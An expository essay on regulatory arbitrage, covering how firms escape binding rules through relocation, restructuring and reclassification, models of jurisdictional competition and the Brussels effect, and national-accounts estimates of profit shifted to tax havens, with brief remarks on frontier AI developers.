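# Regulatory arbitrage: how firms escape binding rules, and what this predicts for frontier AI developers

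## What regulatory arbitrage is and how rules attach to firms

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its legal treatment, or a difference between two legal regimes. The activity continues much as before, but a costly rule no longer applies to it. For example, a company might register in Bermuda while keeping its offices in New York, or a lender might do nearly everything a bank does while staying outside the legal definition of a bank. The term comes from writing about finance, but lawyers now also use it for data protection, employment, copyright royalties and merger review.

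Later authors tend to quote definitions by two American law professors, Frank Partnoy and Victor Fleischer. Partnoy's, from a 1997 article on derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other asset), covers financial transactions designed specifically to cut costs or make profits out of differences between laws. In Fleischer's 2010 abstract, as TaxProf Blog posted it, parties exploit "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" without unduly altering the economics. This definition is wider because it needs only one rule and a way around its wording, whereas Partnoy's needs two different rules. Fleischer's condition about the economics makes some cases hard to classify. If a chemical firm closes its plant and builds another abroad, the business may change a good deal, and whether to call that arbitrage is a matter of degree.

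Ordinary arbitrage closes price gaps. If oil is cheaper in one port than in another, traders buy in the first and sell in the second until the prices roughly meet. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that gaps created by regulation don't close this way. Suppose a financial institution must hold extra capital against a $100 share, at a cost of 1% of the share's value, so that holding the share costs $101. If a derivative with the same payoff carries a charge of only 0.5%, the same position costs $100.50. However many institutions switch to the derivative, most of the 50-cent gap remains until a political decision removes the difference between the two charges. Partnoy allows in a footnote that the observed gap will be smaller than the full difference in regulatory cost.

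So the opportunity does not wear out with use, and it is a little odd that firms don't exploit it more. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, asks why there isn't more arbitrage, given how many gaps the world's laws contain, and Fleischer had already listed legal, business, professional, ethical and political constraints on it. Part of the answer is that arbitrage is only possible under certain conditions. Riles (2014), in *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage*, sets two. The products must be close substitutes, and the legal difference must be stable and large enough to justify the effort of using it. For example, a swap (an exchange of future payments) is the same to an investor whether a bank books it through its New York office or its Dubai office. But to use the Dubai office she has to pay for an adviser with an office there, so she cares whether the Dubai advantage will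 still exist next year.

### Has the term become too broad?

*White shoes in gray areas* (Murray 2025), a doctoral thesis on the history of regulatory arbitrage, finds that the concept became common in the 1980s among writers on financial regulation. It spread after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks came under scrutiny for structuring their assets to avoid rules. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (2026), Murray traces the term to debates about offshore finance in the era of deregulation and complains that some authors now use it as a "catch-all" for legal avoidance in every period. Partnoy, for example, cites work on financiers in ancient Israel who got round a ban on interest by combining other contracts into the equivalent of a loan, and Fleischer finds precedents in ancient Rome. Murray worries that if avoidance looks eternal, all regulation looks futile. Murray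 also objects in the thesis that an abstract noun hides the people who arrange these schemes and the clients who can afford them.

Coendet (2021), in *The Concept of Regulatory Arbitrage*, makes a milder version of the complaint, that scholars have used the concept more often than they have analysed it. Pollman suggests that technical definitions may matter less than the general idea of strategic avoidance. Palan (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on corporate groups, calls the practice systemic and thinks the usual focus on tax has hidden most of it.

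Murray has a point about vagueness, since a term that covers tax shelters, gig work and Roman contracts can't predict much by itself. But the term's breadth doesn't imply that regulation is futile. That depends on how much of the activity escapes the rules, which no definition can establish. Palan, drawing on Riles, holds that any rule can be arbitraged and that someone, somewhere, will probably do it, but this could be true even of a rule that nine in ten firms obey.

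Escaping a rule is not always harmful. Riles gives the example of accounting conventions that differ between countries out of habit rather than policy; traders who get around such differences probably do some good. Partnoy mentions exchange-traded funds, which grew partly because the rules for mutual funds were expensive to follow. Minto, Prinz and Wulff (2021), in *A Risk Characterization of Regulatory Arbitrage in Financial Markets*, borrow a method from toxicology to distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. They ask how likely firms are to use a gap and how badly that would undermine the rule's aim, and they look for a level below which regulators can reasonably expect little or no harm.

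### Avoidance, evasion and the ground between

Avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, while evasion means breaking a rule that does apply and hoping nobody finds out. For example, a company avoids tax if it moves its registered seat to Bermuda and files the papers, but evades tax if it hides a Bermuda account from the tax office.

American courts have long accepted the first. Klehr's *Tax Planning in the Economic Substance Era* (2023), a law firm's guide, quotes the classic judicial statement, from a 1934 appeal, that there is "not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". The taxpayer in that case still lost, because the judges decided that her paper reorganisation of a company was not the kind of transaction Congress had meant. This limit is now a statutory test in US tax law. Where the test is relevant, a transaction must meaningfully change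 the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than tax.

Tests like this leave a wide grey area of conduct that a court might find either lawful or unlawful. The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" for it in 1996. Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal planning technique", and Partnoy's later article is largely a criticism of that phrase. Firms vary in how sure they are that a structure is lawful. Regulators miss things and have limited budgets, and only a small fraction of disputes reach a judge. Fleischer's description seems right for a settled practice, such as choosing where to incorporate, but a new structure is often called legal only because nobody has challenged it yet.

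### How firms do it

Relocation means moving the legal seat, the assets or the activity to another jurisdiction. Fleischer's example is a company that would be better governed under Delaware law but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The move is rational as long as the tax saving exceeds the added costs. The company's operations can stay where they were.

Restructuring means changing ownership, contracts or corporate form so that a rule applies to another entity or to none. Before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms to move responsibility for the data of some 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its American headquarters, where privacy law was less strict. A more disputed case is the licence-and-hire deal, in which a large firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its staff without buying the company. The acting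 head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division has called such deals a "red flag" for dodging merger review, according to ICLE (2026), a research institute that defends them.

Reclassification means changing or describing an activity so that it falls into a less regulated legal category. Uber and similar platforms arrange their business so that the people who work through them do not count as employees and most employment rules do not apply. Firms can also combine methods. Pandora, an internet radio service, bought an ordinary broadcast station so that it would be reclassified and qualify for lower music royalties. Riles describes an offshore fund that sells bank-like services to American investors and escapes capital rules both because it is abroad and because it is not a bank.

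Firms can also avoid a rule by threatening to leave. An exit threat is a firm's statement that it will leave a jurisdiction, or withdraw a product from it, if a government adopts or enforces a rule. Riles quotes the law professor John Coffee on how American banks held off the regulation of derivatives before 2008. In Coffee's account, the banks argued that tighter regulation would force them to move their operations abroad. They could argue this simply because rules differed between countries, even though no foreign government was trying to attract them. When such a threat works, no firm moves, so a low count of departures can mean either that firms found the rule tolerable or that the threat stopped it from being adopted or enforced.

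### Connecting factors

Which of these methods will work depends on how the rule attaches to the firm. The fact that brings a firm under a rule is called a connecting factor. When several states can each point to such a fact, lawyers use the field called conflict of laws to decide between them. Riles gives the example of a contract, signed online, between a bank in London and a bank in the Cayman Islands over assets in Singapore. All three places have some claim to govern it.

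| Connecting factor | Example of a rule | What the firm must change to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | Company law of the state of registration | The register: incorporate elsewhere, or put a new foreign parent on top of the group |
| Tax residence | Corporate income tax on companies managed in the country | The place where directors run the company, or whatever other fact the country's test uses |
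| Place of activity | Bank supervision, workplace law, laboratory permits | The location of staff, premises or machines; for a financial contract, perhaps only the office that books it |
| Nationality of persons | US sanctions law, which binds American citizens abroad | The people: replace them with other nationals, or have them give up their citizenship |
| Sale into a market | EU product safety law | The customers: stop selling there |
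| Origin of key inputs | US export controls on some foreign goods made with American technology | The supply chain: find or build substitutes |

The first two rows mostly involve paperwork. Palan opens his book with two Irish affiliates of Apple that were tax resident in neither Ireland nor the United States. American law based tax residence on where a company was incorporated and Irish law on where it was managed, so a company incorporated in Ireland and managed from the United States could be resident in neither. The two affiliates reported net income of $30 billion and $74 billion between 2009 and 2012. This is easy for corporate groups because a multinational is legally a cluster of separate companies, and most rules apply to one company at a time. Palan cites research on some of the largest American bank holding companies, which had about 1,000 subsidiaries and affiliates each in 1990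 and an average of 3,400 in 2012.

A firm can change where it trades much more easily than where it runs a factory. The insurer AIG was a Delaware company with its main office in New York, but traders at a London subsidiary made the bets that nearly destroyed it in 2008. Riles describes this trading as largely beyond the reach of American insurance and finance regulators. American taxpayers were still liable for $182 billion.

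A firm can escape a rule that attaches to sales only by giving up revenue. Such a rule is called a market-access condition, and it binds anyone who sells into a market, wherever the seller is based. Amazon, for example, largely avoided collecting sales tax for its first fifteen years, because American states could then impose the duty only on sellers with a physical presence in the state. Pollman puts the resulting price advantage over local shops at 8–10%. In 2018 the Supreme Court let states attach the duty to the sales themselves, and sellers could no longer avoid it by keeping warehouses out of a state.

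Many rules use more than one factor to determine which firms they cover. A firm can escape a rule that requires several factors at once by changing whichever is easiest, but if any one factor is enough, it has to change them all. One factor is enough under the GDPR, which covers companies established in the EU and also companies elsewhere that offer services to people there. Facebook's new terms could therefore take users in Asia, Africa and Latin America out of the regulation, but no change of contract could do the same for users in Europe.

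Sometimes the legislature doesn't state the factor, and judges have to supply it. *Regulating Offshore Finance* (Moon, 2019) documents how companies use offshore jurisdictions to opt out of US federal statutes. Moon criticises recent Supreme Court decisions on extraterritorial rules (those a state applies to conduct or persons outside its territory) and thinks these decisions will encourage more opting out. The table describes only legal reach. A state may claim authority over a foreign firm but be unable to enforce it because the firm has no assets, staff or customers there.

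### Binding rules and the evidence about them

Regulatory arbitrage presupposes a binding rule, meaning one that someone other than the firm can enforce against it. A firm has no need to arbitrage a voluntary commitment, because it can rewrite its own published policy if it finds the policy too expensive. The distinction between binding and voluntary rules is not always clear. Riles describes rules that the derivatives industry writes for itself but that courts enforce because the parties have put them into contracts. And a statute without inspectors may constrain a firm about as much as a promise does. Still, a firm that keeps a voluntary code has shown only that it finds the code worth keeping for the goodwill or convenience it brings, which is weak evidence about how the firm would treat an expensive law.

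The question of regulatory arbitrage arises for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they are few, operate worldwide, and face binding rules in only some places. *AI regulation* (2025), an article on how governments compete to lead in AI, predicts that governments and companies will have to trade off the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented national rules.

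Most of the evidence comes from older industries, and it should be read for leakage, which is the share of a regulated activity that continues elsewhere after a rule takes effect, through relocation or through unregulated rivals. Economic models can show when a firm gains by moving, but not how often those conditions hold. National accounts show how much profit companies book in tax havens but are a poor guide to whether any real work moved with it. When a government changes a rule on a known date, researchers can track what firms do next. In finance they can often also compare the firms the rule covered with similar firms it didn't, which provides roughly the strongest causal evidence available on this subject. Shipping is unusual because registers record changes of flag and port inspectors record the condition of ships, so researchers can see both the escape and its effect on safety. For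 clinical research abroad, registries show where trials take place, but evidence of what happened to participants mostly comes from investigations of single cases, which investigators choose because they suspect a scandal. Court and enforcement records show how far a state can reach a foreign firm, at least among the firms it chose to pursue. Threats to leave are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret, because a firm gains from a threat that officials believe whether or not it meant to leave.

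## Models of when firms move and when strict rules spread

Fleischer's test, that the saving must exceed the added costs, is enough for a single deal. But a firm that thinks of leaving a country may also lose customers, and the government may respond. It gains from moving if

C > M + R + K

where C is the compliance cost it saves and M is the cost of the move itself, such as legal fees and exit taxes. R is the revenue it loses, minus what it no longer spends on serving those customers. K is the expected cost of countermeasures, which is the chance that the government responds multiplied by what the response would cost the firm. All four are yearly amounts, with one-off costs spread over several years.

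A hypothetical software company has its registered seat and many of its customers in country A, where a new safety rule would cost it $20 million a year. If the rule binds companies with a registered seat in A, the company can escape it by putting a new parent company in country B on top of the group, while keeping its offices where they are and still selling in A. The move would cost $6 million a year, and the company would lose $2 million in profit on contracts that A reserves for domestic firms. Its lawyers estimate a 25% chance that A will extend the rule to foreign companies. That would wipe out the saving, so K is 25% of $20 million, or $5 million. The costs total $13 million, less than the $20 million the rule would cost, so the company moves.

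Now suppose the same rule binds anyone who sells in A. Having a foreign parent no longer exempts the company, which can escape only by giving up its customers there, who bring in $90 million of profit a year. Even if withdrawing were free and A never retaliated, the company would lose $90 million to save $20 million. It therefore stays and complies, although the rule is no less burdensome than before.

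These decisions depend on the company's guesses. Under the rule on incorporation, it would stay if its lawyers put the chance of an extension above 60%. Under the rule on sales, it would leave if its customers in A brought in much less than $20 million, so market-access conditions are less effective for small countries than for large ones. The inequality also covers only one firm's choice, and activity can shift to rivals that never moved. If only A's own companies bear the cost, competitors from B can undercut them in A. A rule on sales removes that advantage in A but not in other countries.

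### Governments that compete for mobile firms

So far the rule has been fixed, but governments can do this arithmetic too, and may loosen a rule to keep firms from leaving. The standard formal treatment of this worry concerns taxes. George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski, two American economists, published it in 1986. They imagine many small, identical jurisdictions that share a fixed national stock of capital. Capital moves freely, while land does not. Each jurisdiction pays for public services with a tax t on every unit of capital inside its borders. Investors shift their capital around until it earns the same after-tax return r everywhere:

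f′(k) − t = r

Here k is the capital in one jurisdiction and f′(k) is what one more unit of it would produce there. A small jurisdiction cannot affect r. If it raises t, capital leaves until what remains is productive enough to pay the higher tax and still earn r.

This makes public services look more expensive to each government than they are. Let e be the percentage by which the local capital stock shrinks when the tax rises by 1%. A government that cares only about its own residents will raise the tax only if another dollar of services is worth at least 1/(1 − e) dollars to them, or $1.25 if e is 0.2. But the capital that leaves adds to output and tax revenue elsewhere in the country. If all the jurisdictions raised the tax together, no capital would leave and another dollar of services would cost one dollar. Since each acts alone, they all set taxes and services too low.

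If we replace the tax with a compliance cost, we get the usual argument for a race to the bottom, in which governments competing for mobile firms successively loosen their rules. The analogy is imperfect because a government that loosens a rule gives up protection rather than revenue. In the tax model, the race also stops above zero, at the point where residents would lose more in services from a further cut than the extra capital is worth to them. How far the race goes depends on e, or how mobile the activity is.

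Some governments have competed in this way. Pollman describes how Amazon moved its drone research to the Canadian border and the UK while American aviation rules were restrictive and test permits slow. In 2018 Congress told the regulator to be more permissive, but the National Academies of Sciences had already rebuked the regulator, so we can't attribute the change to Amazon's departure alone. After Britain's financial regulator began letting start-ups test products under lighter rules in 2016, Australia, Canada, Singapore and others adopted their own versions. It is less clear that any of this was harmful, since a limited trial under supervision is still far from minimal regulation.

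By contrast, Bradford (2014) reports in *Exporting Standards* that many of the assumptions behind the race-to-the-bottom literature have not held up. Firms did not relocate to pollution havens in large numbers, and capital did not flee higher corporate taxes on the scale feared, although she allows that some examples remain. I would put less weight on this than it first seems to deserve, because nobody moves in Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model either. Its jurisdictions are identical, so they all end up with the same low tax and the capital stays where it was. A low count of departures therefore doesn't show that governments held firm, because firms also stay when governments give in to their threats to leave.

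### Does competition discipline governments?

An older and more optimistic view of the same process comes from Charles Tiebout, an American economist, who argued in 1956 that people reveal what they want from local government by where they choose to live. Some towns offer good schools and high taxes, others offer fewer services and lower taxes, and households move to whichever suits them. A town that wastes money loses residents. On this view, being able to leave protects people from bad government, much as being able to shop elsewhere protects customers.

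The argument needs strong assumptions. People must be able to move freely, know what each town offers, and have many towns to choose from. Jobs must not tie anyone to a place, and what one town does must not affect its neighbours. Pollman cites work by William Bratton and Joseph McCahery on another difficulty. Governments supply laws and services in packages, so a firm that dislikes one rule usually can't escape it without giving up the rest of the package.

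Tiebout wrote about households, but economists have applied similar reasoning to firms and regulators. Tarko (2019) reviews theories of regulatory capture by interest groups, which help explain why democracies often adopt inefficient rules. If firms could choose their regulator, an agency with pointlessly expensive rules would lose firms, and competition might then improve the rules, though Tarko considers this hope unrealistic.

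The longest-running version of the dispute concerns Delaware. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Delaware attracts a large share of big companies and earns substantial fees from them. William Cary, a law professor who had chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argued in 1974 that Delaware had won this business by favouring managers, who decide where to incorporate, and he wanted federal minimum standards. Ralph Winter, another law professor, replied in 1977 that if Delaware law let managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, investors would pay less for shares in Delaware companies. Those companies would then find it harder to raise money and would be easier to take over. Managers who wanted to keep their jobs would therefore choose a state whose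 law investors liked.

Whether competition between states produces good rules depends mainly on whether the people who choose a rule bear its costs. Winter's mechanism works through the share price, so it can only correct harms that fall on shareholders. Suppose a state attracted chemical companies by letting them pollute a river that flows into the next state. The companies' shares would sell for more, and competition between states would reward the lax rule. Tiebout's model assumes this case does not occur. So even if Winter is right about company law, his argument gives little reason to expect good results for rules that protect outsiders, such as most safety and environmental rules.

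### When strict rules spread

Competition between jurisdictions can also tighten rules. The political scientist David Vogel described this "California effect" in 1995. California has a large market and strict consumer and environmental rules, which manufacturers must meet to sell there. If one production line is cheaper than two, a manufacturer will build everything to the Californian standard. Car exhaust limits are the usual example. Once exporters have paid to meet the stricter standard, they have a reason to ask their own governments to impose it on competitors who don't export.

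Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, took this idea to the global level. The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because firms find one strict standard cheaper than several. She calls the effect de facto when firms change their conduct everywhere and de jure when foreign governments then adopt similar laws. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions and says that all of them have to hold:

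- The jurisdiction has a large consumer market, so that few global firms can afford to leave it.
- It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions able to turn the size of the market into working rules.
- It has the political will to make strict rules. In Bradford's view the EU has it and the United States mostly hasn't.
- The rules cover inelastic targets, which can't move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can go elsewhere.
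- Production is non-divisible, meaning that firms do better with one standard everywhere than with a different one for each market.

Market size and inelastic targets explain why firms comply inside the EU, and they correspond to a large R in the inequality. Only non-divisibility explains why firms would also comply elsewhere, and this condition fails when a firm can split its product by market. Suppose the invented company obeys A's rule on sales and is deciding what to sell in other countries. If extending the safer version to them would cost $12 million a year and maintaining two versions would cost $18 million, it will sell the safer version everywhere. If maintaining two versions would cost only $4 million, it will sell the safer one in A and the old one elsewhere, though A's own consumers will be just as well protected.

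Several things can make a product hard to split by country. A global merger can't go ahead in some countries and not in others, so the strictest authority in effect decides for all of them. Bradford calls this legal non-divisibility. Technical non-divisibility arises where engineers can't easily separate a service by region, and she thinks it often applies to data privacy. Economies of scale can make separate versions too expensive even where they are possible. Some firms also want a uniform brand, or don't want customers elsewhere to learn that Europeans get better treatment. But a firm can still run one product under different legal regimes, as Facebook did in 2018 when its new terms divided its users between two of them.

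Bradford claims that when her conditions hold, rival standards do not emerge and the stricter regulator wins. This is close to true by definition, since non-divisibility already means that firms gain more from one standard than from several. The empirical question is how often the conditions hold together, which researchers have to test rule by rule. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that if a de facto effect occurs for AI, multinational AI firms will lobby other governments for similar rules, particularly if California or other American states pass laws like the EU's.

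### A game between governments and companies

Foreign governments are mostly passive in Bradford's account, but the article *AI regulation* gives them moves in a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate conduct on its territory. Companies then comply or move the activity abroad, still hoping to supply customers in the country they left. Finally, the government can accept this or extend its jurisdiction to cover conduct abroad. The article calls the companies' relocation "evasion", but "arbitrage" is the better word here because most of its examples are lawful or arguably lawful.

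Google Books used arbitrage successfully. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law. EU copyright law applied only to acts within the EU, so it did not cover the scanning, and Europeans could still use the service. In a case involving Microsoft, the government extended its reach. An American appeals court held that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in European data centres. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere in the world.

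Arbitrage tends to be easier for intangible products, because a company can deliver them from a distance. A carmaker that moves its factory still has to bring cars through a port where officials can seize them. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing program, faced litigation in the Netherlands and sold the application to a company in Vanuatu, which according to Pollman had no copyright law. But some digital businesses are easy to police. Airbnb has to show customers where its homes are, so officials can use automated tools to find the illegal ones.

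Within one country, the game can end in four ways. The government may decide not to regulate, perhaps because policing arbitrage would cost more than the rule is worth. If it does regulate, all companies may comply, some may comply while others escape the rule through arbitrage, or companies may withdraw from the market. K comes from assuming that a sensible company works backwards from the government's last move. If the company expects the government to extend the rule, it may comply from the start, and nobody observes the countermeasure that deterred it from arbitrage.

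*AI regulation* gives this as part of the reason arbitrage seems "relatively rare", even among firms with digital products. However, it gives no count of cases, and it describes extraterritorial laws as the exception. If governments seldom extend their rules, fear of an extension can't be the whole explanation. Presumably many firms stay because moving is expensive or the rule costs them little.

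According to the article, extensions are exceptional partly because of other governments. If every country applied its rules abroad, companies would face overlapping and sometimes contradictory duties, and would lose economies of scale by making a different product for each market. A company that moves can also share its gains with the new host through jobs and exports, which gives the host a reason to keep its rules loose while other countries bear the harm. In the article's example, Ireland's low taxes and light regulation led Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives, a race to the bottom that companies help to shape.

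The international game also has four possible outcomes. The outcome depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies gain from scale.

| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection, where firms sell similar goods with different warranties |
| International harmonisation | Differences are expensive, and governments can agree on common rules | Merger review, where competition authorities coordinate through international bodies |
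| Unilateral imposition (the Brussels effect) | Companies prefer one strict standard, and no other government insists on a different one | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C sockets on iPhones after the EU required them |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the loss of scale | Rules on online content, which led Google and Meta to leave China |

In a summary of the article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold predict that AI regulation will fragment, with some cooperation inside blocs of friendly countries. They think governments care too much about national security and economic independence to accept anyone else's rules. Those preferences are the authors' judgement, not a result of the game. With different preferences, the same game would lead to harmonisation.

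### What holds firms back

Fleischer and Pollman come at the question from practice. Fleischer, whose article Pollman summarises, lists five constraints on arbitrage:

- Legal constraints include anti-avoidance clauses and economic-substance tests like the one in US tax law.
- Transaction costs include finding a partner, bargaining, and monitoring people who know more than you do. The cheapest structure for regulatory purposes is often an awkward way to run a business.
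- Professional constraints come from lawyers' concern for their own reputation and that of their firm.
- Ethical constraints come from the moral obligations lawyers feel when they advise on schemes that are aggressive but legal.
- Political constraints arise because large companies deal with the same government again and again. One that annoys officials over today's tax structure may need their approval for a merger next year.

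Because arbitrage is so common, he thinks the professional and ethical constraints are weaker than the others and may be almost trivial in practice.

Pollman adds social licence, the bundling of laws with other resources, and the availability of other strategies. Social licence is the public's acceptance of a business, and her main case is Uber. London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017, after a run of scandals. Uber got it back on appeal the next year, for a shorter term than usual, after agreeing to new local management and an independent board for its British operations. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers. These rules raised drivers' earnings by about 23% on average and took away some of what Uber had gained by not treating them as employees.

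New York is better evidence than London, because London's decision cited failures related to public safety and a software tool that Uber companies had used elsewhere to hide from enforcement officers. A firm that avoids a rule openly and lawfully might not have faced the same decision. Pollman also notes that the public has to see the arbitrage before it can object, and that customers who like the product may side with the company. So we should expect social licence to restrain well-known consumer brands more than firms that sell to other businesses.

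Bundling probably matters more for relocation, because it affects nearly every firm that needs skilled people in one place. California has high taxes and high costs, yet technology firms keep opening there because they want its engineers and investors, and because its employment law makes it easy to hire from competitors. When Amazon invited cities to bid for its second headquarters, many offered generous deals, but it chose the Washington and New York areas, two of the most expensive in the country. It soon dropped the New York site after a public outcry. Founders also have preferences about where to live. All this raises M in the inequality, but only for activity that needs those people and places, which a registered seat hardly does.

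The remaining limit is that the inequality compares only moving with complying, while a firm may do better by staying and trying to change the law. Pollman and Jordan Barry call this regulatory entrepreneurship. Uber could classify its drivers as contractors under existing employment law, or at least claim to. But its business did not fit most cities' taxi laws, and a service confined to the few permissive cities would never have reached the size its investors wanted, so it set out to change those laws. The electric scooter company Bird launched in cities whose laws either did not address its service or were unfavorable to it, and then used its riders' support to press officials for new rules.

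### The size of the costs

All these models depend on quantities that have to be measured separately. Zodrow and Mieszkowski show that taxes will be too low if capital is mobile, but the shortfall could be trivial or ruinous depending on the value of e. Bradford's conditions don't specify what a second version of a product costs, and the three-step game contains no cost figures. Some models omit relocation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theoretic study of AI users, developers and regulators, lists the omission of relocation and of competition between regulatory blocs as limitations of its model.

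Outsiders can't easily learn these costs by asking firms. A firm usually knows its compliance costs better than the government does, and if it wants a weaker rule, it has an incentive to overstate them and to understate how hard it would be to leave. Researchers can watch what firms do after a rule changes, but this gives them only a bound. If a company moves to save $20 million a year, they learn that it expected the move to cost less than that, but not how much less.

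## National accounts: how much profit is booked in tax havens

Firms rarely reveal what it would cost them to leave a country, but for corporate income tax, economists can at least estimate how much profit leaves. Profit shifting means booking profit in a low-tax country that was earned by activity elsewhere. No company reports how much it shifts, so researchers infer the amount from national accounts and related statistics, which record the wages and profits of all the companies in a country.

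### How a group moves profit

The companies in a multinational group trade with one another at prices the group sets itself. This gives it three ways to shift profit:

- **Prices charged within the group.** A subsidiary in a high-tax country sells cheaply to a sister company in a tax haven, or buys from it at an inflated price.
- **Internal loans.** The haven company lends money to the high-tax subsidiary, which deducts the interest from its taxable profit.
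- **Transfer of intangibles.** The group moves patents, trademarks or algorithms to the haven company, which then collects royalties from the rest of the group or payments from customers.

Suppose a shoe company's French subsidiary makes $100 million in profit a year and pays tax at 25%. The group transfers its trademark to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, and that subsidiary charges the French one $80 million a year to use it. Taxable profit in France falls to $20 million, and the tax bill from $25 million to $5 million. The group saves $20 million a year without moving its shops, designers or customers.

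Tax law addresses this with the arm's-length principle, which requires companies in a group to charge each other what unrelated companies would. The haven subsidiary should also have paid a market price when it acquired the trademark. But the trademark is unique, so officials may have no comparable sale to check these prices against, and tax agencies are short of staff. Companies shift more profit through intangibles and services than through loans. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) attributes only about 15% of shifted profit to interest, with Luxembourg as the main exception.

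### Comparing foreign firms with local ones

Company accounts leave out most shifted profit. Tørsløv and colleagues checked Orbis, a commercial database of accounts from public registers, and could trace only 17% of multinationals' global profits to particular subsidiaries. Apple made €55.3 billion in 2016, but its subsidiaries in Orbis accounted for only €2 billion of that. Bermuda has no public register, and the Swiss and American registers don't show income.

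So they turned to foreign affiliates statistics, which most rich countries, including the larger havens, began publishing around 2010. These record the wages and profits of firms that foreigners control. Subtracting them from the national accounts, which cover all firms, leaves the figures for local firms. Tørsløv and colleagues then divide profits by wages for each group and treat the excess in havens as shifted:

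shifted profit = (foreign firms' ratio − local firms' ratio) × foreign firms' wages

In 2015 foreign firms in Ireland reported about $8 of profit for every dollar of wages. In *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, a 2026 update of the study, Gidron, Wier and Zucman put the ratio for local firms at about 0.5. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign firms in Ireland paid $10 billion in wages and so reported $80 billion in profit. At the local ratio they would have made $5 billion, so the method counts the other $75 billion as shifted. The 2022 article puts the local ratio at 0.68, which would lower the shifted profit in this example to $73.2 billion. With the real wage bill, the estimate for Ireland is $106 billion.

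The total for all havens in 2015 is $616 billion, or 36% of the profits that companies book outside their home country. Some small havens don't publish the statistics, so the researchers estimate those havens' figures from investment income and from what American companies report about their affiliates there.

The subtraction is only right if, without profit shifting, foreign firms would earn as much per dollar of wages as local ones. They might earn more because they own more machinery, face less competition or do more research. Tørsløv and colleagues test this on American multinationals, whose foreign affiliates US statisticians have surveyed for decades. In the 1960s and 1970s, affiliates in havens were no more profitable than affiliates elsewhere. By 2015, haven affiliates made $3.46 of profit per dollar of wages, against $0.46 elsewhere, and allowing for industry, capital and research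 spending did not remove the gap. The havens also employed only 8% of the affiliates' research workers in 2014. The statistical test is weak because the public data cover just seven haven countries or regions, but I find it hard to think of a reason other than profit shifting for the gap to have grown so large.

Tørsløv and colleagues make a second estimate from different data, using the payments that move profit into havens. They add up the royalties, fees and interest that havens receive beyond what is normal for economies of their size. This comes to $646 billion, close to the first figure. They say the two methods also agree for individual havens, but that seems overstated, since the first method gives $47 billion for Luxembourg and the second gives $88 billion. The world total is more reliable than the figure for any one country.

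### The series from 1975 to 2023

Gidron and colleagues estimate that companies shifted 4% of foreign profits to havens in 1975 and 34%, or $1,038 billion, in 2023. The share was 22% in 1998, stayed near 20% through the 2000s, and jumped from about 22% in 2010 to 36% in 2015. They suggest that the growth of American technology companies may explain the jump. Governments lost less than 1% of their corporate tax revenue to this shifting in 1975 and about 8% in 2023. Much of that increase came from the growth of multinationals. During the 2000s the shifted share barely changed, but the revenue loss rose from 3.6% to 6.1% because foreign profits had become a larger part of all profits.

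The estimates for years before 2015 are much less certain than the later ones, because the researchers have long records only for American companies. They assume that profit shifting by all other companies grew at the same rate.

The share of multinationals' foreign profits shifted to tax havens peaked at 37.1% in 2016, shortly before the United States reformed its corporate tax at the end of 2017. It fell to 31% in 2021 and 2022, then rose to 34% in 2023. American multinationals account for the whole decline after 2018. They shifted 51% of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41% in 2023, while the share for all other multinationals rose from 27% to 31%. These changes nearly cancel out, so the world figure for 2023 is almost the same as for 2018, and the fall is clear only when measured from 2015 or 2016. A little under half of the drop since 2015 comes from a change in the mix of firms, because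 American companies shift a larger share of their profits than others and earned 26% of all foreign profits in 2023, down from 34% in 2015.

Gidron and colleagues note that the share had previously been rising by 0.7 percentage points a year and would have passed 40% by 2023 at that rate. They take the break in trend as a sign that reforms had some effect, though they don't claim to have shown that reforms caused it.

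### Why anti-shifting efforts fell short

In 2015 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, launched a package of 15 measures against profit shifting. It promised in its report that the measures would make such tax-planning structures ineffective. Gidron and colleagues think the package disappointed because it mainly tried to enforce the arm's-length principle more strictly. Tax rates still differed between countries, and corporate groups still set their own internal prices, so the reason to shift profit remained. They cite research finding that stricter enforcement mainly created more work for tax professionals.

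The gap stayed open, as Partnoy's argument would predict. Gidron and colleagues expect more from a well-enforced minimum tax rate, such as the 15% that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021. Another option is to stop taxing each subsidiary separately and divide the group's worldwide profit among countries by a formula. If the formula were based on sales or staff, a group could no longer lower its tax bill just by moving a trademark.

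### What the 2017 US reform changed

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act cut the American federal rate from 35% to 21%. It also exempted most foreign profits from American tax when companies brought them home, added a new tax on lightly taxed foreign income, and offered a reduced rate on foreign income from intangibles held in the United States. Clausing (2020), in *Profit Shifting Before and After the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act*, points out that these changes had conflicting effects on the incentive to shift profits abroad. The lower rate weakened it, but the exemption for foreign profits strengthened it.

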